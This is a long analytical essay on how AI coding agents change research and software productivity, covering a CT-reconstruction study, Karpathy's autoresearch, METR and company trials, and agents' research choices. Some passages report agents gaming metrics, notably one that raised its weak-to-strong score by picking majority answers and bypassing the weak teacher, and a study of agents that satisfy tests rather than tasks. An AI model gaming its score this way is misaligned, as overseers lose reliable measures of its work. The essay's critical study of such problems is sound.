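| Scanner geometry | Wrote the code | Supervised many rounds until the basic images were physically correct |
| 26 published methods | Wrote a solver for each and tuned it for 20 rounds | Set targets and moved the agent between problems |
| A very small new solver | Combined parts of the other solvers over 40 rounds | Had the idea of combining them, and suggested directions in the last 20 rounds |
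| Records and results | Saved the settings, images and score of every run | Checked for padding and for gaps in the records |

### Where the human time went

The agent added 13 of the 26 solvers in two days in May 2026. The scanner geometry took far more supervision, and more human effort than any other part of the study. The Mayo scanner circles the patient while the patient moves through it, so its measurements form a spiral, and software has to convert them into flat slices before any of the solvers can use them. A mistake in that conversion could produce slightly wrong images without crashing anything, and every solver would then learn from those images. The agent also kept missing very clear flaws when it inspected the images.

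For the rest of the project, the group estimated human effort from the version history, counting 7.5 minutes for each commit that changed the source code. It concluded that the solvers and the benchmarking had taken people "on the order of hours".

The estimate is weak, mainly because it assumes 7.5 minutes per change and nobody timed the work. At 20 minutes each, the same 100 changes would take 33 hours. The estimate also includes no time for most saved changes, because they altered only results. But people were reading results, redirecting the agent and auditing its records throughout, and three minutes of attention to each of the 1,100 rounds would add 55 hours.

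Maier and colleagues conclude that instructing an agent takes far less work than coding by hand. That is believable for the solvers, since 13 in two days is fast. But nobody wrote the same solvers by hand for comparison, and the conclusion doesn't account for the group's expertise. One member of the group had helped write the projector, the scanner simulation software that all the solvers depend on. A newcomer would probably have needed longer to get the geometry right, or might not have noticed that it was wrong.

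Working quickly may also have reduced accuracy. On the Mayo scans, 11 solvers did no better than filtered back-projection. One was a learned primal-dual network, a respected method that scored 0.72 on the breast scans. The agent may have implemented it incorrectly, or the method may not suit the Mayo scanner's geometry. The group acknowledges that the agent's solvers may differ in detail from the official ones. A specialist who had spent a month on one method would be more likely to know which explanation was right.

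### What the agent did not think of

The agent did not invent a new reconstruction method, and it needed human guidance even to combine existing ones. On the breast scans, it worked alone on the very small solver for 20 rounds and stalled at a score of about 0.50. The score rose to 0.62 after a person began suggesting directions the agent had not tried. The resulting solver had 195 parameters, while the best solver had about 466,000 and scored 0.89.

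The search on the Mayo scans also stalled until a person suggested new directions after round 20. The group takes this as evidence that agents stop exploring too early. But the group didn't run the agent for another 20 rounds without suggestions, so it might have improved further by itself. The weakness may also be specific to Claude, since other companies' models explored markedly more in the group's related work on MRI.

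People also decided what to measure, which led to the result the group considers most important. After the agent had ranked the solvers on noise-free breast scans, the group added mild noise to the test scans, about 1–2% where the X-rays passed through the most tissue. The best solver's score fell from 0.89 to zero, and the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one (0.04). Retraining the solvers on noisy scans restored much of the order and returned the old winner to first place. The agent's score for the breast scans was computed without noise, so further tuning against it would not have revealed the problem.

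### Karpathy's autoresearch

The CT group borrowed its loop from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In March 2026 he released "autoresearch", in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. As Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes it, the system has three files:

- One prepares the data, and nobody changes it.
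- One holds the model and the training program, about 630 lines of code. The agent may rewrite any of it.
- One, called program.md, holds the instructions, and this is the part the person controls. Even so, Karpathy said that AI had written 90% of it.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent whose instructions covered what to do, what to leave alone, and when to stop and report. Each experiment had the same short time limit. The agent decided what to change, and a change stayed only if it improved the score.

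Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, all of which he then applied to a larger model. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the time to train that model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

Some of the 20 were probably luck. Suppose that none of the 700 changes had any real effect and that scores varied only by chance. An agent that keeps every change that beats the best score so far would still keep a few. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on:

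1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

So chance alone would produce about six "improvements". Karpathy also reported that some gains from one session did not hold up in the next. The test on a larger model is better evidence, because a change that only looked good by luck would be unlikely to help there. It shows that the 20 changes worked as a set, but not which of them mattered.

Critics objected that this was just AutoML, an established set of methods that automatically search for good settings. Kahn notes that AutoML systems mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis. Karpathy replied that his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments, but he acknowledged on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that without more specific instructions it did something close to tuning settings. One commenter there argued that ordinary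 search software would have found most of the agent's changes much faster.

What the agent tried depended heavily on Karpathy's instructions. For a second round, he told it to take ideas from modded-nanogpt, a project in which people had already worked on speeding up the training of a small model. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also added new components to the network, some of which helped. Training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Because the gain came partly from Karpathy's choice of where to look and partly from the work of the people on the other project, it shows that an agent can find and adapt good ideas but is little evidence of whether it can come up with them itself.

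### Other people's runs

Other users gave their agents more computers, different goals or their own ideas.

SkyPilot, a company whose software runs jobs on rented computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs. SkyPilot's *Scaling Autoresearch* reports that the agent tested 10 to 13 combinations at once, whereas an agent with one GPU would test one change at a time. It also worked out that some of its GPUs were faster than others, so it screened ideas on the slower ones and confirmed the winners on the faster ones. It matched the best score of a one-GPU agent in about 8 hours, compared with 72 hours in the company's simulation of that agent. But it used about 128 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as the one-GPU agent, so the time saved is worth it only for people who have GPUs to spare.

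Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, told an agent to improve the quality and speed of a model that used company data. According to Kahn, the agent ran 37 experiments overnight, and Lütke reported a 19% gain in performance. Kahn doesn't say which changes Lütke kept or whether anyone checked the gain on new data.

On Hacker News, an Nvidia employee described a different division of work, in which the person supplied hypotheses as well as a goal. The employee was training sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to study the inner workings of language models, and some of the units had stopped responding to any input. The employee had several ideas for a fix that required changes to the core code, and used Claude to try them alongside ideas from published papers. The employee didn't say how well any of the fixes worked.

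Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, followed a developer who was compressing a large language model by storing some of its numbers in fewer bits. The 2-bit version broke tool calling, which coding agents depend on, so the developer replaced it with a 4-bit version that handled it well. A model can lose such an ability while its scores on other tests barely change, and an agent optimizing a single score has no reason to check for the loss.

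### What authors disclose

Many papers now state how their authors used AI. These statements help show which work the AI did and which the researchers did, and a few are detailed.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and found that engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Agents wrote the code behind every number and figure in the paper, and wrote the first draft from the authors' analysis notebooks. The authors say they verified the code, and that the research questions, study designs, choice of methods and interpretations were their own.

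The boundary is less clear than it sounds. Whoever writes the first draft chooses which result comes first and how strongly to word it, and later edits may leave many of those choices in place. Analysis code also involves many small decisions, such as how to handle incomplete records. The researchers may well have checked all of these, but the statement doesn't describe how.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) examines whether a formal written assignment makes an agent's work easier to review. Schmalbach wrote the study design, and an agent based on Claude did the rest. It built the test tasks, started 64 runs of other coding agents, ran the 192 reviews of their work, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper.

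Schmalbach's experiment ran as planned, but a second person would have been useful at its weak points. Every run passed its hidden tests, so the tasks were too easy to show whether formal assignments make the work more correct, a possibility the design had anticipated. Models from the same family did the tasks, reviewed the results and managed the study, so a shared preference for a certain kind of report could have raised the scores. Schmalbach acknowledges both problems and calls a repeat with human reviewers the most important next step. He also preserved all the prompts, reviews and scripts, which makes his study easier to audit than one based on Microsoft's internal data.

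Three other papers describe a narrower role for AI:

- The author of *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of coding agents that deliver what the tests check, had agents help write the software that ran the experiments. The author reviewed their design choices and kept the experimental decisions and the interpretation.
- Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, used an agent to sort written survey answers into themes. People supplied the major ideas, while the agent added minor ones and did the "grunt work".
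- In *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of who is responsible for agents' work, the first author used AI to collect documents and write scripts but classified every document himself. The second author, who later rechecked some of the labels, let an AI assistant draft them and made each final decision.

In the last two studies, the main scientific judgment was the classification, and the researchers kept control of it. In the Microsoft study, the judgment lay more in the design, and the researchers delegated all the coding. Researchers seem to keep control of whichever step readers would be most likely to question.

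These statements are biased. Authors are responsible for their papers and get the credit for what is in them, so they have little reason to say that an agent had a good idea. They also rarely say how long they spent checking the agents' work or how many errors they found. All five papers are about coding agents, so their authors probably know more about delegating to them than most researchers.

### Universities and company laboratories

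The CT study's GPU time was cheap by the standards of a large laboratory. At $3 an hour, its 134 GPU-hours would cost about $400, while the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. The paper's main text doesn't include the cost of running Claude, which may well have been higher than the cost of the GPUs, because Claude is an expensive model and it read results and rewrote code over 1,100 rounds.

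Short time limits also affect the results. Two of the CT methods could not finish within the 20-minute limit, so they have no score. In Autoresearch, a change that speeds up the first few minutes of training could make a longer run worse. Laboratories can test promising changes at full scale. Karpathy expects them to use swarms of agents to tune small models and then move the best ideas up to larger ones, with people optionally contributing "on the edges". He calls this "just engineering", but acknowledges that it is much more complex at scale, since the code for training a leading model is far longer than his 630 lines.

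The CT study gives some reason to doubt that it will be easy. The solvers were self-contained programs that an agent could test in minutes, like the training program in autoresearch. The scanner geometry took the most supervision. It was more like a laboratory's infrastructure, because everything else depended on it and its errors were hard to see.

It is hard to say how common this way of working is at universities. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention a study by Yang that searched for Claude Code users among 16,000 scientists by looking for the credit line the tool adds to commits by default. This method misses users who turn the line off or keep their code private.

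Universities also have to train people, whereas a company can hire researchers who already know how to build an experiment. Writing a published method from scratch is a common exercise for new doctoral students, and the agent did it 13 times in two days. A student who delegates it to an agent gets the solver sooner but may not learn why it works. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports this concern, but it studied people learning a software library, so the effect on research training could be larger or smaller.

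The CT group's account shows that the skill still matters, because someone had to recognize that the geometry was wrong, see image flaws that the agent had missed, and know which combinations of methods were worth trying. Maier and colleagues call this person only "a human coordinator". They don't say whether it was a student or a professor, and they didn't measure what anyone learned.

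## Productivity studies of software developers

Unlike the CT project, most studies of software developers compare people with and without agents, or the same people before and after they adopted them. These studies count finished tasks, pull requests and releases, whereas researchers mainly produce findings. The results therefore apply only partly to research, and how much depends on the kind of code and how people discover errors in it.

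### METR's trials

In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source contributors working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI but thought it had sped them up. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Much?* that the developers accepted only 44% of the code the AI generated and spent 9% of their time waiting for it. They worked with it interactively rather than handing over whole tasks. Tools and habits have changed so much since then that the 19% is now mainly of historical interest.

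The projects also differed from most research code. The participant who writes at domenic.me worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The maintainer of a project like that already knows where everything is, while an agent has to discover it. A researcher writing a new script for a single experiment has no such advantage, though one working on a laboratory's training system might. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to carry over to research, including to the respondents to Anthropic's 4x poll.

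METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low because some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

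A few such tasks can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two more that take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the eight, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts 56 hours to about 19, nearly a threefold gain, though that figure is too high if she would never have done the two long tasks by hand. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real error is probably smaller than in this example.

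Developers could predict to some extent which tasks AI would speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up across METR's data and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, a forecast they made before knowing whether they could use it. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. These gains are modest, but the data included only tasks that developers were willing to submit.

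A similar trial inside an AI laboratory would probably run into this problem sooner, because so many staff already rely on agents. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each person to use AI for all tasks or for none. The second design would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial's rules, but would make it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

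### A company with a target of 2x

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of their pull requests and when they used Cursor (an AI code editor) and Claude Code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

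Other things changed at the company during those months, so He and colleagues also estimated how much of the rise came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If an adopter's output rose by 50% and those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be about 36% (1.5/1.1). Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

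The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimated gain is 42% in the simplest model, but only 14% and 18% in two models that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. The 18% estimate is not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these stricter models attribute too much of the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI, and so understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but people who produce more code also accumulate more AI use, and the study can't fully separate this from the effect of AI on output.

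The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the total number of pull requests. This is good evidence that engineers did not simply split their work into smaller pull requests to meet their target, although AI may also write longer code than people do, and nobody measured the value of the added code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

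The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. Developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the week after they merged AI-written code, but the increase for new features was almost as large, so they seem to have been busier in general.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Because review changed this much, the stable merge rate is less reassuring.

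The evidence on quality also applies poorly to research. This company sells customer-support software to businesses, so someone is likely to complain when a feature breaks. But an evaluation script that drops some of the test questions may still print a believable score, in which case nobody will know to undo the change.

The productivity results apply better to machine-learning research. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, output rose by 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Experiment code is usually new, so it probably gains more than the infrastructure it runs on. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, and the study couldn't separate the effect of age from that of technology.

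He and colleagues think their estimates are better treated as an upper bound than as an industry average, because the company was unusually well placed to benefit. It was enthusiastic about AI, set no limits on spending, had many new repositories and pushed people to use the tools. But its Claude Code bill in April 2026 was only $856 per developer, while the median OpenAI researcher used about $50,000 of AI at list prices in October. The bound may therefore not apply to a laboratory whose staff use nearly 60 times as much AI, although there is no evidence that gains keep growing at that level of use.

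By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but output per developer had only doubled. AI's share of the code, which Anthropic also reports, is therefore a poor measure of how much more developers produce.

### Microsoft's rollout

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, in the week of January 5, 2026. Up to April 29, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than predicted without the tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers based the prediction on 461 days of earlier data, which showed how the engineers' output moved in relation to that of colleagues who never used either tool.

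The method assumes that nothing else set adopters apart after January 5. As a test, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, when there should have been no effect. They found a change of −1.1%, well within the range of chance. The gain after the actual rollout lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

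Microsoft's engineers had already used AI assistants in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is the additional gain from command-line agents. This may be one reason it is lower than the gain at the company with the 2x target, where most developers had previously used little AI.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter agent use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. This comparison is weaker evidence, because an engineer who spends a week in meetings will use an agent less and merge less code even if the agent makes no difference. The researchers treat the pattern as an association.

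In a similar comparison, the gain was 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation. They suggest that people used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's systems better. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences.

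The main analyses include only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout. That would exclude many researchers, who may run dozens of experiments without merging any code. Still, some of the engineers' survey responses would be familiar to researchers. One engineer reported making "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past". A senior developer often needed five to ten prompts to clarify an assignment and waited 10 to 15 minutes each time, but used the time to review code or attend meetings.

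Murphy-Hill and colleagues leave open whether the extra output justifies its cost. They cite a press report that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the heaviest user's tokens could have cost over $1.4 million. The employees were competing on a leaderboard of token use, which gave them a reason to run agents whether or not the work was useful. The figures cover Meta's staff in general, so they don't show how its AI researchers work.

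### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and measured their output at several stages, from lines of code to releases (published versions of a program). They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which finish a task on their own.

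The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the week of adoption would have been a poor comparison because many who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows developers' estimated output after adopting all the tools, relative to using no AI.

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
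| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at every stage, and part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. Without autonomous agents, commits rose to about 2.4x, still far more than the 1.3x for releases. Developers may also have put more into each release instead of releasing more often.

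Demirer and colleagues explain most of the pattern with weak links. Each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and some human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to publish, and a surplus of one barely makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. An elasticity of 0 means that two inputs can't replace each other at all, and the Cobb-Douglas function that METR applied to Anthropic's code has an elasticity of 1.

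A simplified version of their model shows what that number implies. Let *x* be the amount of code that reaches a stage and *h* the human effort at that stage, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = ((*x*⁻³ + *h*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output is 1.24 times what it was, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26 times. If people also double their effort on the later stages, 2.8 times the code gives about 2.3 times the output. So most of the benefit depends on whether developers put the time they save into those stages.

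This affects the estimates of Anthropic's speed-up. METR's simplest calculation turned an eightfold rise in merged code into 2.8 times the output. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same rise gives less than 1.26 times, unless people also put more effort into the rest of the work. Kwa argued that engineers would not merge eight times as much code unless the extra code could partly replace other work. But the developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as many lines while their releases rose by only 30%, so people evidently do produce far more code than their finished work requires when it takes little effort. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic counts only merged code, which has already passed through some of these stages.

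The gains shrank again once software reached the public. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and to a lesser extent in Google's Play Store, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were worse or people need longer to discover them.

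The principle probably applies to research better than the numbers do. Agents can multiply the number of experiments, but someone still has to decide which results to believe and what to do about them. The 30% figure covers public software, not the internal code that most laboratories depend on. Many research projects also have no release to count. Their closest equivalent is a result that changes what a team does next, which is much harder to measure.

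### Code at AI organisations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code closer to that of machine-learning researchers. It analyses the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter. The share of these pull requests with a detectable trace of AI rose from zero in early 2024 to 17% by the end of the study.

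The 17% figure is probably too low, since users can turn off the credit line that agents add to commits. Robbes and colleagues looked for credit lines and agents' instruction files in 128,018 GitHub projects and found that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Their estimate counts every project with any sign of an agent, so it is consistent with agents contributing to a lower share of individual pull requests.

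Human review has also declined at the AI organisations. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so some of the decline came from a change in which projects were active. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines across all pull requests, including those with no trace of AI.

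Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a review than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors. The people who used agents may therefore have already been working in projects with less review, in which case AI did not cause the gap.

METR also has estimates for people whose work is closer to research. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven METR technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, more than half of them researchers, academics or doctoral students. The median self-reported gain in value across the whole survey was 1.4x to 2x. The low end is close to the 1.46x that He and colleagues measured, although they measured pull requests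 rather than value. None of these estimates comes from a trial in which researchers did research with and without agents.

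## Agents' research choices compared with researchers' choices

Productivity studies measure what people produce with agents, but not whether an agent would choose well on its own. Agents' choices matter more as people hand over more work. By Anthropic's own index, tasks led by Claude made up 26% of the company's research and development in August, and Claude chooses the method in those tasks. Several groups have compared agents' choices with researchers', from a single step in a debugging session to how a whole project is run. Agents did best when a score quickly showed whether a choice had worked.

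### The next step

Anthropic replayed 129 moments when researchers had taken a detour in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, did so 51% of the time.

In this test, the models only had to beat researchers' known mistakes. When the researcher's choice was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

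A rough calculation puts the two results together. Suppose that a fraction *d* of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves. Claude would then win

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the time. This reaches one half only when *d* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong at two out of every three decisions before Claude's choices matched theirs overall. If they went wrong at one in five, Claude would win 29% of the time.

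Real sessions also contain many moments where the researcher's move was adequate but unremarkable, and Anthropic didn't test those. If they made up half of all moments, with detours a fifth and strong moves the rest, and Claude won half of them, its overall win rate would be about 44%.

The judge's hindsight probably exaggerates the difference between the two sets. Almost any sensible alternative looks good compared with a move that failed, while an equally good alternative to a successful move has no result to support it.

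A good suggestion from an agent may save a researcher an afternoon, and a poor one takes a minute to read and reject if she recognizes that her own idea is better. When an agent works alone, nobody makes that comparison.

### Methods for a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the released model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The released model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

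Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training should not be expected to run 52 times faster. A person with a month to work would also get well past 4x. The test still shows that an agent can choose its own optimizations very well when every attempt is timed and checked.

The weak-to-strong project gave agents a research problem with no known solution. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this, researchers have a small model label training examples, with many mistakes, and train a larger model on those labels. The aim is to bring out as much of the larger model's ability as possible. The score is the "performance gap recovered",

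PGR = (*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the performance of the weak teacher, *C* that of the strong model when trained on correct answers, and *S* that of the strong model when trained with the method being tested. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean about 65% and a PGR of 0.97 about 79%.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of its authors scored 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, scored 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined running time. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

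The setup of the comparison favored the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose among methods using the same data that produced the final score. One of their approaches was to train with many random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next.

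Their methods were better than luck, though. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports tests of the two best methods on kinds of data the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

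The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. In its account, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 on the original task, where another method reached 0.93. The team also used only a very simple way of asking the model for its preferences. The trial therefore shows that one method didn't transfer in one attempt, and the best method might have done better.

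People chose the problem, built the scoring method and gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The directions were deliberately vague, but they helped. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. More detailed guidance made things worse. When the team prescribed a workflow, the agents rushed through plans they would otherwise have tested with small experiments first.

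The researchers' expectations weren't a reliable guide either, since the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This depends on a score that agents can't raise without making progress on the research problem. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it instructed the strong model to pick that answer and skipped the weak teacher. This was a good way to score well, but it provided no evidence about weak supervision.

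### Ten known problems

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten faults that safety researchers already know how to measure. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

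The score covered three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the evaluation software calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method that closed 0.4 of the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 0.4, while one that closed 0.9 on two and nothing on the third would score zero. The software also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

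For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods transferred better than those in the weak-to-strong project, and the use of several benchmarks is a likely reason. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

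The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers couldn't test or revise their proposals. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which isn't surprising for training methods that nobody had tried. The best agent method was the best of roughly 150, while there were only about four human ideas per fault, so the agents had many more chances of a lucky result. Chen and colleagues don't treat these results as a direct comparison.

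A second experiment gives better evidence about the value of researchers' choices. In 30 runs, the agent started with a researcher's idea, which it had to implement faithfully before it could abandon it. In another 30, the agent chose its own direction. The two sets of runs scored about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

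This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong project, where starting directions helped a lot. However, those directions were vague, and Wen and colleagues had found that specific ideas written in advance worked worse than vague ones. The later agents also began by reading a shared survey of published work, which may have guided them as a human direction would.

The survey probably mattered because these are well-studied problems. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, building on an earlier published method. The agents mostly followed the field's choices, which were good, so the result doesn't show how well agents would choose on a problem with little literature.

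In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behavior, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been optimizing that score, so the real difference in behavior may be larger. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't extend to alignment in general.

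### Choosing what to investigate

In these projects, people had already decided that the problem was worth solving. There is little evidence on whether agents could make that decision, partly because planning makes up so little of their recorded use at places like OpenAI. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred.

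Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was very confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The 19 models agreed with it between about 41% and 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%.

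Claude Fable 5 did best and was the only model to score above the range that chance would explain for a single model. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the best of 19 models guessing on 92 pairs would typically get about 60% right. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which is some sign of real ability.

Researchers' judgment is not a very reliable standard either. Before the discussions and without the confidence filter, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies only to fairly clear cases. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than success, because nobody carried out the proposals. Wen and colleagues question whether taste matters at all if people judge it only by results, since a diverse set of attempts might do as well.

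In a smaller, informal test, *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* hid everything except the main finding in each of four AI safety papers and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments, with up to 64 tries each. Together, the models found 10 of the 12 hidden results in one paper but only 2 of 7 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the newer Fable 5 on all four papers.

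Four papers are too few to rank the models, and a proposal that isn't in the paper may still be a good one. With 64 tries and no penalty for bad ideas, the test measures whether a model can think of an experiment. A researcher with computing time for only four experiments has to know which ones to run, which is harder.

### Whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' results in detail. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use, rented GPUs and web access.

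One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to detect, without waiting for correct answers, that changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables less accurate.

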